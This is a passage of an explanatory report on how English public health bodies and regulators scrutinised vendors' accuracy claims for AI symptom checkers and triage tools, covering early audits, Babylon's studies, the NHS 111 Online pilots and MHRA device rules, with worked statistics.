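# How public health bodies vetted vendor claims about AI diagnostic and triage accuracy

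## What an accuracy claim for a triage tool means, and who checks it

A symptom checker is software that asks a patient about symptoms and suggests causes, a level of urgency, or both. It does part of the work of triage, which is sorting patients by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. Nurses, receptionists and telephone call handlers have long done this sorting, and from the mid-2010s public health systems began to buy or pilot software to do some of it. They also bought software that reads medical images, such as mammograms. Buyers of both kinds of software usually first learn about a product from an accuracy figure that the seller produced. Buyers, regulators and outside researchers have since tried to check such figures, and England's National Health Service (NHS) has the longest record of these attempts.

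Triage software appeals to health systems because it could direct some emergency patients to a pharmacy or family doctor, freeing staff for the rest. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 12% of emergency department visits would be better handled elsewhere. But the software can make two kinds of error. Under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient needs, can kill. Over-triage, advising more urgent care than the patient needs, fills waiting rooms and delays care for sicker patients.

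### What goes in and what comes out

The user of a triage tool enters an age, a sex and a complaint, answers some follow-up questions, and gets a result. In *Appendix 1* to its guidance on stand-alone software, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, lists the usual outputs: conditions that match the symptoms, a sign of seriousness such as a "red flag", recommended treatments, and a next step such as seeing a GP or going to A&E (the hospital emergency department). The next step is called the disposition, and it is the final advice the triage gives.

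A claim that a triage tool is "accurate" could refer to its diagnoses or to its triage advice, and a tool can be good at one and bad at the other. If it mistakes a heart attack for a clot in the lung but tells the patient to call an ambulance, its triage advice is right despite the wrong diagnosis. Across ten studies, Wallace and colleagues found that symptom checkers put the correct condition first in 19% to 38% of cases, while their triage advice was right in 49% to 90%.

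The oldest design is a questionnaire with fixed rules. Clinicians write a tree of questions, each answer determines the next question, and every branch ends in a recommended level of care. Call handlers on NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent problems that are not emergencies, use this kind of questionnaire. Two callers who give the same answers get the same advice, and a reviewer can trace a bad outcome to the branch that produced it. The design works less well for patients whose complaint fits no branch or fits several.

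A probabilistic model starts from estimates of how common each condition is and how often it causes each symptom. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a condition given the symptoms is proportional to the product of these two numbers. If condition A is ten times as common as condition B, but the patient's symptom is five times as likely in someone with B, A is still twice as probable. Further rules turn the ranking of conditions into advice on where and how urgently to seek care. Most of the well-known commercial symptom apps of the 2010s, among them Ada, Babylon and Buoy, combined such a model with software that translates typed words into a fixed vocabulary of symptoms. Estimates that suit one country may be wrong for another, where different diseases are common.

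Developers train large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, then tune them to give useful answers. The models contain no explicit table of diseases and generate both their questions and their advice as text. They handle a patient's own words far better than a menu does. But the same description of symptoms may produce different advice on two runs, and a supplier can change the underlying model without any visible change to the product. A tester therefore has to run each case several times and record the model version.

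### The measures, worked on 1,000 users

To measure accuracy, a tester needs cases and a correct answer for each. The cases are very often vignettes, which are written descriptions of invented patients, such as a 58-year-old man with an hour of chest pain and sweating. The correct answer, called the reference standard, may be an expert panel's verdict or the diagnosis the patient eventually received.

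Suppose 1,000 people use a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, and 20 of them have a real emergency. Sensitivity is the share of people with an emergency whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without one whom it does not flag.

| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags an emergency | 18 | 147 | 165 |
| Tool does not | 2 | 833 | 835 |
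| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 18 of the 20 emergencies and misses 2, which are the under-triaged patients. It also raises 147 false alarms, which are over-triage. Of the 165 people it flags, 18 have a true emergency, or about 11%. This share is the positive predictive value. An emergency department can expect about nine in ten of the people the tool sends not to have an emergency, even though both headline percentages looked good.

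Overall accuracy, the share of all users whom the tool sorts correctly, is (18 + 833) ÷ 1,000, or 85%. A tool that never flagged anybody would score 98%, because it would be right about all 980 non-emergencies. When emergencies are rare, a tool that misses all of them can therefore have higher overall accuracy than one that catches most of them.

"Safety" figures have the opposite weakness because they don't count over-triage. Studies of triage tools often report safety as the share of cases in which the advice was at least as urgent as the reference standard required. By that measure, the maker of a tool that sent all 1,000 users to hospital could truthfully advertise it as 100% safe, even though its specificity would be zero and 980 people would make a needless trip. A safety figure is therefore worth little unless the over-triage figure is reported with it.

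The mix of cases matters as much as the choice of measure. The first large audit of symptom checkers, published in 2015, used 45 vignettes, of which a third were emergencies. Given 300 vignettes in that proportion, the same imaginary tool would catch 90 of 100 emergencies and raise 30 false alarms among the other 200. Its positive predictive value would now be 75%, only because the share of emergencies has risen from 2% to 33%. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better from a test to routine use, provided that the test cases resemble the patients, but a sensitivity estimate is imprecise if the test includes few emergencies. Catching 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

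A buyer who sees only an average also cannot tell whether a tool is less accurate on emergencies or on minor cases. One of the studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed tested the symptom checker of WebMD, an American health website, on 42 vignettes of eye conditions. Two thirds of the triage advice was right, but the figure was 88% for non-urgent cases and 39% for emergencies. In two other studies, which used general medical cases, the tools did better on emergencies than on minor complaints, probably because the makers had set them to err towards caution.

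### What studies have counted as accurate

People mean different things by a correct answer from a triage tool. For *Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems*, Ilicki (2022) searched the literature in September 2021 for studies of patient-operated triage software with an AI component. Only six primary studies and two earlier reviews qualified, and the six primary studies differ in almost every respect that affects measured accuracy.

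| Software and year | Cases | What counted as correct | Who set the reference standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 online symptom checkers, 2015 | 45 vignettes | Emergency, non-emergency or self-care advice matched; if a tool offered several, the most urgent counted | Fixed in advance |
| Babylon, 2016 | 102 vignettes | Several measures, including accuracy and safety | Three expert clinicians |
| Quro, 2018 | 30 vignettes | One of the top three suggested conditions was right or, more strictly, two of them were | In-house specialists |
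| Babylon, 2018 | 100 vignettes | Safe: at least as urgent as the judge's minimum. Appropriate: within the judge's range | One senior doctor |
| Swedish triage algorithm, 2020 | 276 real patient histories | Right about whether the patient needed an urgent physical examination | Majority vote of five GPs |
| Eight symptom apps, 2020 | 200 vignettes | Safe: no more than one level less urgent than the reference | Three outside GPs |

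Quro, an Australian chatbot, scored 67% under one of its two definitions of accuracy and 83% under the other, and neither definition concerned urgency. In the 2020 comparison of apps, an app could place a patient one step too low and still count as safe, and the apps scored between 80% and 98% on that measure. The review by Wallace and colleagues reports these app scores as triage accuracy, and their average, 90.1%, is the top of its range across all studies. The gap between 49% and 90% therefore partly reflects how the studies defined accuracy, and it would be a mistake to read it as a difference in product quality.

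Unlike the other five studies, the Swedish one used the histories of real patients. Ilicki's table shows this, although the text describes all six as vignette studies. The algorithm correctly classified 74% of the non-urgent cases and 42% of the urgent ones, so its sensitivity by the definitions above was 42%. The study tested only one algorithm, and the five GPs who set the standard did not always agree. Still, 42% is the lowest figure for urgent cases in the six studies, and it came from the material closest to practice.

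Disagreement among doctors is the harder problem, and better test design cannot remove it. Deciding whether a patient with a two-day fever should see a GP today or tomorrow means weighing a small risk against the use of an appointment, and Ilicki argues that clinicians cannot settle what correct triage is until they settle how much risk is acceptable. Doctors agree on clear-cut vignettes but disagree on realistic ones, and real patients are seldom clear-cut. Testers can use real records instead, but the recorded diagnosis often rests on a physical examination, which the software could not perform. If testers drop those cases, the test covers only patients who needed no examination. Comparing the software with doctors also favours the doctors when a panel of other doctors supplies the right answers.

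In most of the studies Wallace and colleagues reviewed, clinicians entered the cases instead of patients, a fault that is easier to fix. Clinicians know which details matter and what to call them, so the scores show how the software performs when experts use it. Ilicki recommends writing vignettes in patients' own language and having lay people enter them, then choose among the tool's suggestions.

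Five of the six primary studies, all but the 2015 audit, had authors who declared a conflict of interest, typically because they worked for the maker. Ilicki works for Platform24, a triage vendor in Stockholm, and assessed the papers alone. A vendor's employee has some reason to stress how hard the measurement is, so the conclusion that no study can overcome certain limits calls for a little caution. Anyone can check the table of definitions against the original papers, so it does not depend on that judgement.

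### Who checks in England

Several public bodies touch a triage tool before or after it reaches patients, and each looks at something different.

Commissioners decide which health services to buy for a population. Local commissioners were called clinical commissioning groups until 2022, when integrated care boards replaced them. NHS England, the national body that oversees the service, buys or sponsors some products centrally, and GP practices and hospitals buy others themselves. A buyer can make evidence a condition of the contract, or insist on a head-to-head test, in which several products are run on the same cases and judged against the same reference standard. This gives commissioners more leverage over an accuracy claim than anyone else, though they may not have the staff to use it.

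The Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects providers of care, such as GP practices and online doctor services. Inspectors may ask how a practice uses its software safely, but the CQC does not certify the algorithm.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a treatment or technology works well enough, for what it costs or saves, to be worth using in the NHS. Its verdicts influence buyers, but they are not a licence, and companies can sell a product that NICE has never examined.

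The MHRA enforces the law on medical devices, and so decides what a company must do before selling one. Its device classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III, which includes pacemakers and hip replacements. An NHS guide for innovators lists symptom checkers that offer medical advice among the digital tools that may count as devices.

### Class I and self-declaration

Under the MHRA's rule in *Appendix 1*, a symptom checker that counts as a device falls into Class I unless it "allows direct diagnosis", which moves it to Class IIa. It allows direct diagnosis if it provides the diagnosis by itself or gives decisive information for making one, or if the maker claims that it can perform like a clinician, or support one, in diagnostic tasks. With lay users, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough. A company's advertising can therefore change its device's class, so a claim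 to match doctors, such as Babylon made in 2018, should interest the regulator as well as the buyer.

Under the rule, software that only directs people to suitable care, for instance by telling them to see a GP or go to A&E, is unlikely to be a device, even though this advice, called the disposition, is the output that sends a patient to hospital or keeps them at home. A tool that ranks possible conditions without saying where to go may still need to meet device law.

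Manufacturers certify Class I devices themselves. According to NHS guidance for developers, the company assembles documents showing that the product meets the essential requirements of the law, declares that it conforms, and applies the UKCA mark, the British conformity mark. Devices in Class IIa and above need an assessment by an approved body, an independent organisation that the MHRA oversees. So nobody outside the company has to rerun a vignette or look at the reference standard before a Class I symptom checker goes on sale. Wallace and colleagues thought this was wrong for software that gives medical advice to the public, and wanted regulators to review the test data with help from independent experts.

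By then the government had accepted much of the point. In *Chapter 10* (2022) of its response to a consultation on device law, it promised to classify medical software by an international risk framework, so that scrutiny would better match the danger. Of the 189 respondents on that question, 82% were in favour. The first new duties to take effect covered products already in use. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to collect safety data more systematically and report serious incidents under stricter rules, according to the MHRA's *Implementation of the future regulations* (2026).

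Draft pre-sale rules followed in May 2026, and lawyers read the software provisions differently. Abreo (2026), in *Draft UK Medical Device Amending Regulations*, described more finely graded risk classes, particularly for software. McAdams (2026), in *MHRA publishes draft regulations for medical device reform*, saw no update for software and presumed that the MHRA was waiting for an expert commission to report. Latham & Watkins gave the most specific reading in *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), which said that medical software would generally stay in Class I in Great Britain, while current European Union law generally puts it in Class IIa. Critics who spoke to the health service magazine HSJ (2026) called the draft "a disgrace" and warned that a company could self-certify a chatbot for severe mental illness "in the same category as a walking stick".

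One clause in the draft, new regulation 19D, would prohibit claims about a device's performance, including its accuracy, that the evidence does not support. Abreo notes that the MHRA could order a company to change or remove such claims. Europe already has a similar ban. The regulator could use the clause against an inflated accuracy figure, but only after publication and only if somebody had checked the figure. Under the firms' timetable, the regulations would be adopted in December 2026 and take effect in June 2027, and most existing devices would have three more years to comply.

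The expert commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its chairs, a hospital doctor and a GP, wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any technology "has to prove its worth". Robinson's *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (2026) says the recommendations include a review of the device regulations as they apply to software and a way to identify which version of an AI product is in use. Identifying the version would matter a good deal to a buyer, because an accuracy figure applies to the version that was tested. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Ministers had meanwhile tabled amendments to the Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for medical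 devices, as Healthcare Today reported in *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026).

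## 2015 to 2017: the first audits and the NHS 111 Online pilots

### An audit of 23 products

The first large audit of symptom checkers appeared two years before the NHS began to pilot such products for its urgent-care line. In *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, Semigran, Linder and colleagues at Harvard (2015) ran 45 vignettes through 23 free products. A third of the vignettes described emergencies, such as a clot in the lung, a third described cases for a doctor but not for A&E, such as an ear infection, and a third described complaints that people could treat at home, such as a cold. Only 15 of the products gave triage advice. The other eight offered only a diagnosis, according to Comstock, in *Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*.

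Across 532 tests, the triage advice was right 57% of the time. It was right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases that needed a doctor and 33% of self-care cases, and most errors were over-triage. Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) later pointed out in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* that one product, iTriage, recommended emergency care for every case. Doing so gets the 15 emergencies right and the other 30 cases wrong, for a score of 33%. Product scores in the audit ranged from 33% to 78%.

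For a commissioner choosing one product, the range of scores matters more than the average. But each product was scored on at most 45 cases, so its score had a wide 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that reasonably fit the data). The interval ran from 19% to 48% for the worst product and from 64% to 91% for the best. The audit had enough cases to distinguish the best product from the worst, but too few to rank two products that scored ten points apart.

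Schmieding and colleagues repeated the audit in 2020 with the same vignettes and 22 products. The median product was right 55.8% of the time, against 59.1% in 2015. The products had also become less cautious. In 2015 they made nearly three over-triage errors for every under-triage error, and by 2020 the two were almost equally common. The median product recognised 86% of the emergencies in 2015 and 52% in 2020, while median specificity for emergencies rose from 82% to 93%.

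Some of this change may come from the method. Only eight of the 15 triage products from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved. One research assistant typed in every case. When a product linked different advice to different diagnoses, the researchers took the advice for the diagnosis listed first, whereas the 2015 team had taken the most urgent advice. But that rule affected only three products, and separate 2020 data on 36 products also showed a low median sensitivity for emergencies, 61.5%.

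*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* compared the software with 91 American adults who had no medical training. Given the same 45 vignettes, they triaged 60.9% correctly on average, compared with 58% for the 15 products from 2015. The products were better at spotting emergencies, at about 81%. In the 2020 data, four of the 22 products beat the median layperson at deciding whether a case was an emergency, and five did at deciding whether it needed professional care at all, but none did both.

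The median product listed the correct condition first in 45.5% of cases in 2020, up from 35.5%. But the vignettes had been public for five years, and Schmieding and colleagues warned that developers may have adjusted their software to them. At least one company had used them during development.

### Babylon tests its own product

That company was Babylon, a London firm that offered symptom checking and video consultations with GPs through a phone app. Six of its staff, including Ali Parsa, who headed the company, described the symptom checker and a test of it in a technical report, *Sorting out symptoms* (Middleton, Butt and colleagues, 2016). The report describes a design based on fixed rules and a points score, unlike the probabilistic kind of model later associated with the company.

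The user picks a part of the body and answers 10 to 12 multiple-choice questions. Some answers, such as a seizure, are red flags and lead straight to A&E. Others do so only when combined, such as chest pain with shortness of breath. The remaining answers add or subtract points, and the total helps determine whether the software recommends a GP, a pharmacy or care at home. The software shows the most urgent outcome that the answers triggered.

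Late in development, the team ran 33 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit through the tool, leaving out the rest because it did not yet cover children. They wrote that it did significantly better than the audited products had on average, but held back the figures for a later version of the report. They also used the results to make final changes to the tool, so those vignettes were no longer an independent test of it.

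The figures that Babylon later advertised came from a separate exercise with 102 new vignettes, written by a medical expert whom Babylon employed but who had not worked on the product. The reference standard was the majority view of three expert clinicians. Professional actors played the patients in mock consultations with 12 doctors and 17 nurses, then entered the same cases into the app.

The published percentages can be turned back into counts, which are easier to judge:

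| Correct advice for the case | Cases | Babylon app | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or pharmacy | 38 | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| GP | 47 | 39 | 33 | 31 |
| A&E | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| All cases | 102 | 90 (88.2%) | 79 (77.5%) | 75 (73.5%) |

The report's text gives the doctors' score as 75.5%, but its table gives 77.5%, which matches the counts. Babylon's score rose to 90.2% when a medical expert typed in the cases instead of the actors.

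The app correctly triaged all 17 emergencies, but a tool that missed one emergency in six on average would still get all 17 right about one time in 20. The app also sent seven other cases to A&E that did not need it, so 29% of its A&E advice was over-triage.

Middleton and colleagues reported that the app was 100% safe, compared with 98% for the doctors and 97% for the nurses. These figures depended on a further judgement about which errors were dangerous. The app under-triaged two cases, but the reviewers counted both as safe because they thought self-care was medically reasonable. An internal review classed three of the nurses' decisions as unsafe. The report lists two missed emergencies for the doctors, although the table implies three.

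The set-up also made the app's task easier than it would be in practice. Actors could study the case beforehand and ask a supervising clinician when a question did not fit the script, which a patient at home could not do. The company itself suggested that some of the doctors' and nurses' errors arose because actors strayed from the script in conversation, which would have lowered the human scores but not the app's.

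Babylon used the more flattering of its two accuracy figures to sell the product. LittleSis' *Babylon Health and NHS, UK Health Agency have/had a generic relationship* preserves a brochure for NHS practices that compares 90.2% for Babylon with 77.5% for doctors and 73.5% for nurses. Babylon's figure came from a medical expert using the app, while the doctors' and nurses' figures came from consultations with actors. McCartney (2017), in *Babylon*, reports that an information sheet for north London residents went further and described the study as "independent". McCartney, a GP, objected that nobody had tested the app in real life and that the company had not published the vignettes.

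Outside checks were rare and small. In *Online out of hours triage or 20 questions*, Adrian Brown of St George's, University of London, reported testing a free app with ten minor complaints that did not need an out-of-hours consultation. The app advised self-care or seeing a pharmacist for five of them. For the other five, including a one-day cough in a healthy 25-year-old, it advised messaging or consulting a GP. Ten scenarios chosen by one researcher cannot overturn the company's score of 34 out of 38 on self-care cases, but Brown had no stake in the result. The app sold GP video consultations, so cautious advice could also bring the company income.

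### Four products in four regions

By then the NHS was already trying out the Babylon app on patients. The 111 telephone line took 15 million calls in 2016/17 and the number was rising, so NHS England wanted to move some callers to an online service. It started four pilots in early 2017, each with different software.

| Region | Product | What the user saw | Start in 2017 | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
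| North Central London | Babylon | App with a chatbot | 30 January | 1,480,000 |
| West Yorkshire | NHS Pathways | Website | 6 March | 819,000 |
| Suffolk | Expert 24 | Website | 6 March | 631,000 |
| West Midlands | Sense.ly | Avatar that responds to speech | 13 March | 4,600,000 |

NHS Pathways was the health service's own product, an online version of the questionnaire that 111 call handlers use. The other three came from companies. Local 111 providers ran the pilots with the suppliers. In London the provider was a not-for-profit organisation led by GPs, according to Digital Health.

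Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from NHS England's *NHS111 Online Evaluation* (December 2017). The copy on the open web is marked "official-sensitive" on every page. It is on the website of askmyGP, which sells online consultation software to GP practices and so competes with some of the suppliers in the pilots. This gives askmyGP a motive to publish an awkward document, but the main figures match those that HSJ reported after obtaining the evaluation, so there is little reason to doubt the copy.

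The pilots recruited people who were already seeking help. Callers waiting in the 111 queue heard a recorded message about the online service, and in two regions they could also receive a text with a link. Local teams also tried methods such as general marketing and texts from GP practices. The queue message combined with automatic texts moved the most people to the online service. By 30 June 2017 the four services had 10,902 downloads or registrations and 8,671 completed triages, and about three quarters of the people who began a triage finished it. Most users were between 18 and 35, and more were women than men.

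NHS England put uptake at 2% to 15% depending on the site, and about 6% on average. Longman, writing on askmyGP's site, calculated 1.2% by dividing the 8,671 triages by the 750,000 phone calls expected from 7.53 million people over five months. This probably understates uptake, because it treats the whole West Midlands population as covered from the start, although the pilot area grew during the trial. Elsewhere in its evaluation, NHS England gave the population of the four pilots as 4.5 million. Even at 6% uptake, the users were a small, self-selected group.

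### Where the software sent people

NHS England compared the pooled dispositions of the four pilots with those of the telephone line from February to June 2017.

| Disposition | Online pilots | 111 telephone line |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance (999) or emergency department | up to 20% | 21% |
| GP, dentist, pharmacy or other primary care | about 40% | 60% |
| Self-care | 18% | 14% |
| Call back from a 111 clinician | about 20% | not listed |
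| Other services | about 2% | 5% |

The telephone figures were stable over the year. In September, 14% of triaged calls led to an ambulance, 9% to advice to go to A&E and 59% to primary care, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 MDS Statistical Note* (2017). Pulse, for example, reported the difference in primary care in *NHS 111 apps send 20% fewer patients to GP than telephone service*.

Much of that difference comes from the callbacks. The software had passed a fifth of online users to the telephone service, so they had not yet received a final answer. If they had then received the same mix of advice as ordinary callers, the share of online users sent to primary care would have risen from 40% to about 52%, and the share given emergency advice from 20% to about 24%. The online services would then have given emergency advice more often than the phone line, even though their users were young.

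NHS England instead took the milder dispositions as a sign that online users had less serious problems. Simon Abrams, who chaired the out-of-hours providers' body Urgent Health UK, gave Pulse the same explanation. It is plausible, but the dispositions cannot confirm it because they came from the software under test, and a tool that under-triaged its users would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would have required assessing the same patients by another method.

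Pooling also hid how differently the products behaved. The Leeds site, which ran NHS Pathways, sent 61% of its users to primary care or other non-emergency services, while Sense.ly in the West Midlands sent 11% to primary care and told 37% to call 111. In Suffolk, where numbers were small, 39% were told to call 111, while in London only 4% were told to call or received a call back. Sam Shah, who led the evaluation work at NHS England, told a conference that the pilots could not be examined separately because their symptom checkers worked in different ways, though for a buyer those differences were the best reason to examine them separately.

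Longman objected that GPs who audit their own patients class about 0.5% as emergencies, so software that sent 20% to 999 or A&E would multiply the use of emergency services ten or twenty times. The table does not support a tenfold increase, because the phone line already sent 21% to those services, and people who call an urgent-care line are sicker on average than people who contact their GP.

Babylon stated in its own report on the London pilot that its app guided 40% of users to self-care, against 14% for the phone line. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues noted in their 2019 review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, that the 40% included people who had only received an information leaflet. Without them the figure was 15.6%, close to the phone line's. Babylon also reported that all 74 of its referrals to urgent or emergency care were appropriate.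 Even if the company judged those cases fairly, they cover only people the app flagged, so the result does not measure how many emergencies the app missed.

### The clinician test in the appendix

One part of the evaluation compared the products with clinical judgement. It takes up less than a page of the 44-page document, in an appendix that summarises work by the Health Innovation Network, an NHS innovation body. Senior clinicians tried each product outside the laboratory and answered set questions about its clinical accuracy and usability. They agreed with Expert 24 in 95% of 43 responses, with Babylon in 84% of 32, with NHS Pathways in 59% of 41 and with Sense.ly in 30% of 10.

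These are small samples, and a Wilson interval shows how much they can support. It is a standard way to put a 95% range around a percentage, and it behaves sensibly when samples are small or the percentage is near 100. For a share p observed in n responses, with z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Expert 24's 95% corresponds to 41 agreements out of 43, so p is 0.953 and z²/n is 0.089. The formula gives 0.916 ± 0.071, or 85% to 99%. The same steps give the other rows.

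| Product | Agreements | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 24 | 41 of 43 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Babylon | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
| NHS Pathways | 24 of 41 | 59% | 43–72% |
| Sense.ly | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

Expert 24's interval lies wholly above those of NHS Pathways and Sense.ly, and Babylon's lies wholly above Sense.ly's. The intervals for the other pairs overlap, but products with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Newcombe's method does this by combining the two products' Wilson limits. Babylon leads NHS Pathways by 26 points, with an interval from 5 to 43, which just excludes zero. Expert 24 leads Babylon by 11 points, but the interval runs from −3 to 27, so the data do not show which was better. The interval for the difference between NHS Pathways and Sense.ly, from −5 to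 52, also includes zero. The test supports placing Expert 24 and Babylon above the other two, but not a full ranking from first to fourth.

Even that assumes every response was an independent case. If each clinician tried several cases, a strict clinician would disagree repeatedly, and 41 responses would carry less information than 41 separate opinions. Suppose each clinician gave four responses and the correlation between one person's responses was 0.2. Statisticians would then divide the sample sizes by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6, leaving about 20 effective responses for Babylon and 26 for NHS Pathways. The interval for the difference between those two would then include zero, but the interval for Expert 24's lead over NHS Pathways would still exclude it. The summary doesn't give the number of clinicians, so readers can't calculate the right correction from it.

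The appendix also omits information a buyer would want, including a description of the cases and whether every product was tested on the same ones. It does not record whether the clinicians settled on their own answer before they saw the software's, which matters because people agree more readily with advice they have already seen. Most importantly, "agreement" does not distinguish over-triage from under-triage. Clinicians wrote that NHS Pathways could offer more self-care advice, which suggests over-triage. They also complained that Expert 24 asked too few questions and that they struggled to find the right path in Sense.ly.

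In separate usability laboratory sessions run by NHS Digital, which managed the health service's technology, users tried the products and compared the advice with what the 111 phone line gave them. The results suggested that Expert 24 and NHS Pathways tended to rate problems as more urgent than the phone line did, and that Babylon was the only product to give less urgent advice. Sense.ly's avatar gave all five of its users the same result, a call from a 111 nurse, which may be safe but does not triage them.

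### "Viable" and "safe"

After seeing those results, NHS England concluded that each of the four systems "offered a viable solution" and that the pilots had shown a safe service could be launched. Juliet Bauer, NHS England's chief digital officer, had already told Healthcare Leader in the autumn of 2017, before the evaluation was complete, that the four products were "all viable" and could triage as well as the phone systems.

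The evaluation could not support the word "safe" because it did not follow up users after triage or count missed emergencies. In Suffolk and London, the services asked users what they intended to do. Most planned to follow the advice, but those told to go to A&E or call 999 often said they would see a GP or look after themselves instead. NHS England suggested that these users had probably answered a question inaccurately and then corrected for it. Some may equally have had an emergency and underestimated it. Hospital and GP records could have shown which explanation was right.

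In September 2017 someone asked under the Freedom of Information Act how many safety complaints the NHS had received about the four products since January 2015. NHS Improvement, which collected safety reports for the health service, replied that it held no such figure and suggested asking NHS England, the MHRA and NHS Digital (*FOI Patient safety complaints regarding medical triage applications*, 2017). It added that its incident reports, which did not count as complaints, might mention the products. The evaluation does not use these reports.

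Following up the users would have helped, but 8,671 triages were too few to prove a service safe. By the rule of three, when a test finds no cases of a rare event among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. If NHS England had traced every user and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 2,900. HSJ reported that NHS England expected 15.6 million online inquiries in 2020. At that rate, about 5,400 of them would be missed emergencies.

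The satisfaction figures are weaker than they look. NHS England wrote that over 1,500 users had reported a good experience and that at least 70% were positive. Across the four regions, 1,549 people gave feedback: 17 in Leeds, 25 in Suffolk, 44 in the West Midlands and 1,463 in London. If 70% to 80% of them were positive, the number with a good experience was closer to 1,100. The London ratings, 94% of the total, came from Babylon's own data, and the Suffolk ratings came from Expert 24, with a response rate of 8%. People seldom know at the time whether their triage was correct, so a satisfied user may have received the wrong advice.

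The savings forecast was also flawed. It assumed that a third of phone calls would move online within three years, as seemed to have happened in Australia, and subtracted one call for each online triage. But a few pages earlier, NHS England's own analysis of the Australian data had found only one fewer call for every eight online triages. At that ratio, 15.6 million online triages would replace about 2 million calls.

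NHS England acknowledged many of these limits. It described the pilots as short and some user groups as small, and said it was not comparing the products because the regions differed in population and in how they promoted the service. It did not recommend one product over another. It wrote that a better evaluation would need larger data sets, and data connecting each triage to the patient's later care.

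This is a fair defence of the pooled dispositions, which could not have supported a ranking, but a less convincing defence of the conclusion. Calling four products viable means judging each against a minimum standard, and the evaluation had none. If one product passed with 30% agreement from clinicians, it is hard to see what result would have failed it. The ten responses were too few to condemn Sense.ly and gave no reason to approve it. NHS England could have asked for another hundred cases before reaching a verdict.

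NHS England proposed to gather the missing evidence by expanding the pilots, and local commissioners were already buying the tools. By early 2018, HSJ reported, NHS England was encouraging commissioners to adopt one of them, and Sense.ly told the magazine that 16 clinical commissioning groups were using its product. Merseyside planned to launch the NHS Pathways website at about that time. The evaluation was still unpublished, so Chambers and colleagues, whose review was meant to inform the development of the online 111 service, had to use a draft that had appeared online. They repeated the range of 30% to 95% for clinicians' agreement and warned that the products were hard to compare because the numbers of responses were uneven.

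### North West London turns Babylon down

Eight clinical commissioning groups in North West London wanted to know whether Babylon's symptom checker would reduce demand for GP appointments. Babylon said it had won a competitive procurement, and the commissioners planned a pilot in about 16 practices. Before the pilot, a small group of patients tested the symptom checker in September 2017, with six focus groups drawn from across the area, as Pulse's *Babylon GP appointment app raises fears of patients ‘gaming’ system* reported from board papers.

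The patients were mostly interested in reaching a GP faster. Some in the focus groups pointed out that people could game the symptom checker by giving whatever answers would get them an appointment. The commissioners had wanted the tool mainly to reduce demand. They concluded that it was unlikely to do so, and their board decided not to go ahead with the pilot.

An October board paper on the decision stated that patients in the test had "effectively manipulated the system" to get appointments. After HSJ reported this, the commissioners called the paper incorrect and replaced the claim with the milder account of what the focus groups feared might happen. Babylon called the original "factually incorrect and deeply misleading" and said that no pilot had taken place and that it had no assurance that anyone had carried out robust user tests. Yet in a joint statement with two of the commissioners'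 partners, printed in Pulse, the company accepted that patients had cared more about faster access to a GP than about the symptom checker.

People may not behave as they tell focus groups they will, so the commissioners did not prove that the app would have failed. But they had asked whether patients would answer truthfully, which no accuracy figure covers. The 2016 study measured how well the software sorted patients when actors answered from a script, and a patient who wants an appointment has a reason to answer untruthfully. Software that sorts honest answers perfectly will still send that patient to a GP. The commissioners learned this before they had paid for a pilot, and began work on an alternative with 17 GP practices.

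## 2018: Babylon's claim to match doctors

In November 2017, despite North West London's refusal, Babylon launched GP at Hand, an NHS service in which patients used a phone app to book appointments, see a GP by video and describe their symptoms to a chatbot. On 27 June 2018, in a presentation streamed from the Royal College of Physicians in London, Babylon announced that its AI could give health advice "on-par with practicing clinicians". According to the press release, reproduced in London Loves Business' *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors in global healthcare first* (2018), the AI's accuracy on 100 invented cases was 80%, against 64% to 94% for seven doctors, and the safety of its triage advice was 97%, against 93.1% for the doctors. The AI also scored 81% on questions from the exam that trainee GPs must pass, which the release compared with 72% for "real-life doctors".

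Babylon's evidence was a paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), that it posted on its own website without peer review. Ten of the 13 authors worked for the company. According to the paper, Babylon had not yet released the version tested, so the figures did not apply to the app patients were using that June.

### How the system reached its advice

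Babylon's 2016 symptom checker added up points according to fixed rules. Babylon replaced it with a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The network had three layers: risk factors, the diseases they make more likely, and the symptoms those diseases cause. Babylon took disease frequencies from epidemiological data where it could, and medical experts estimated how often each disease produces each symptom.

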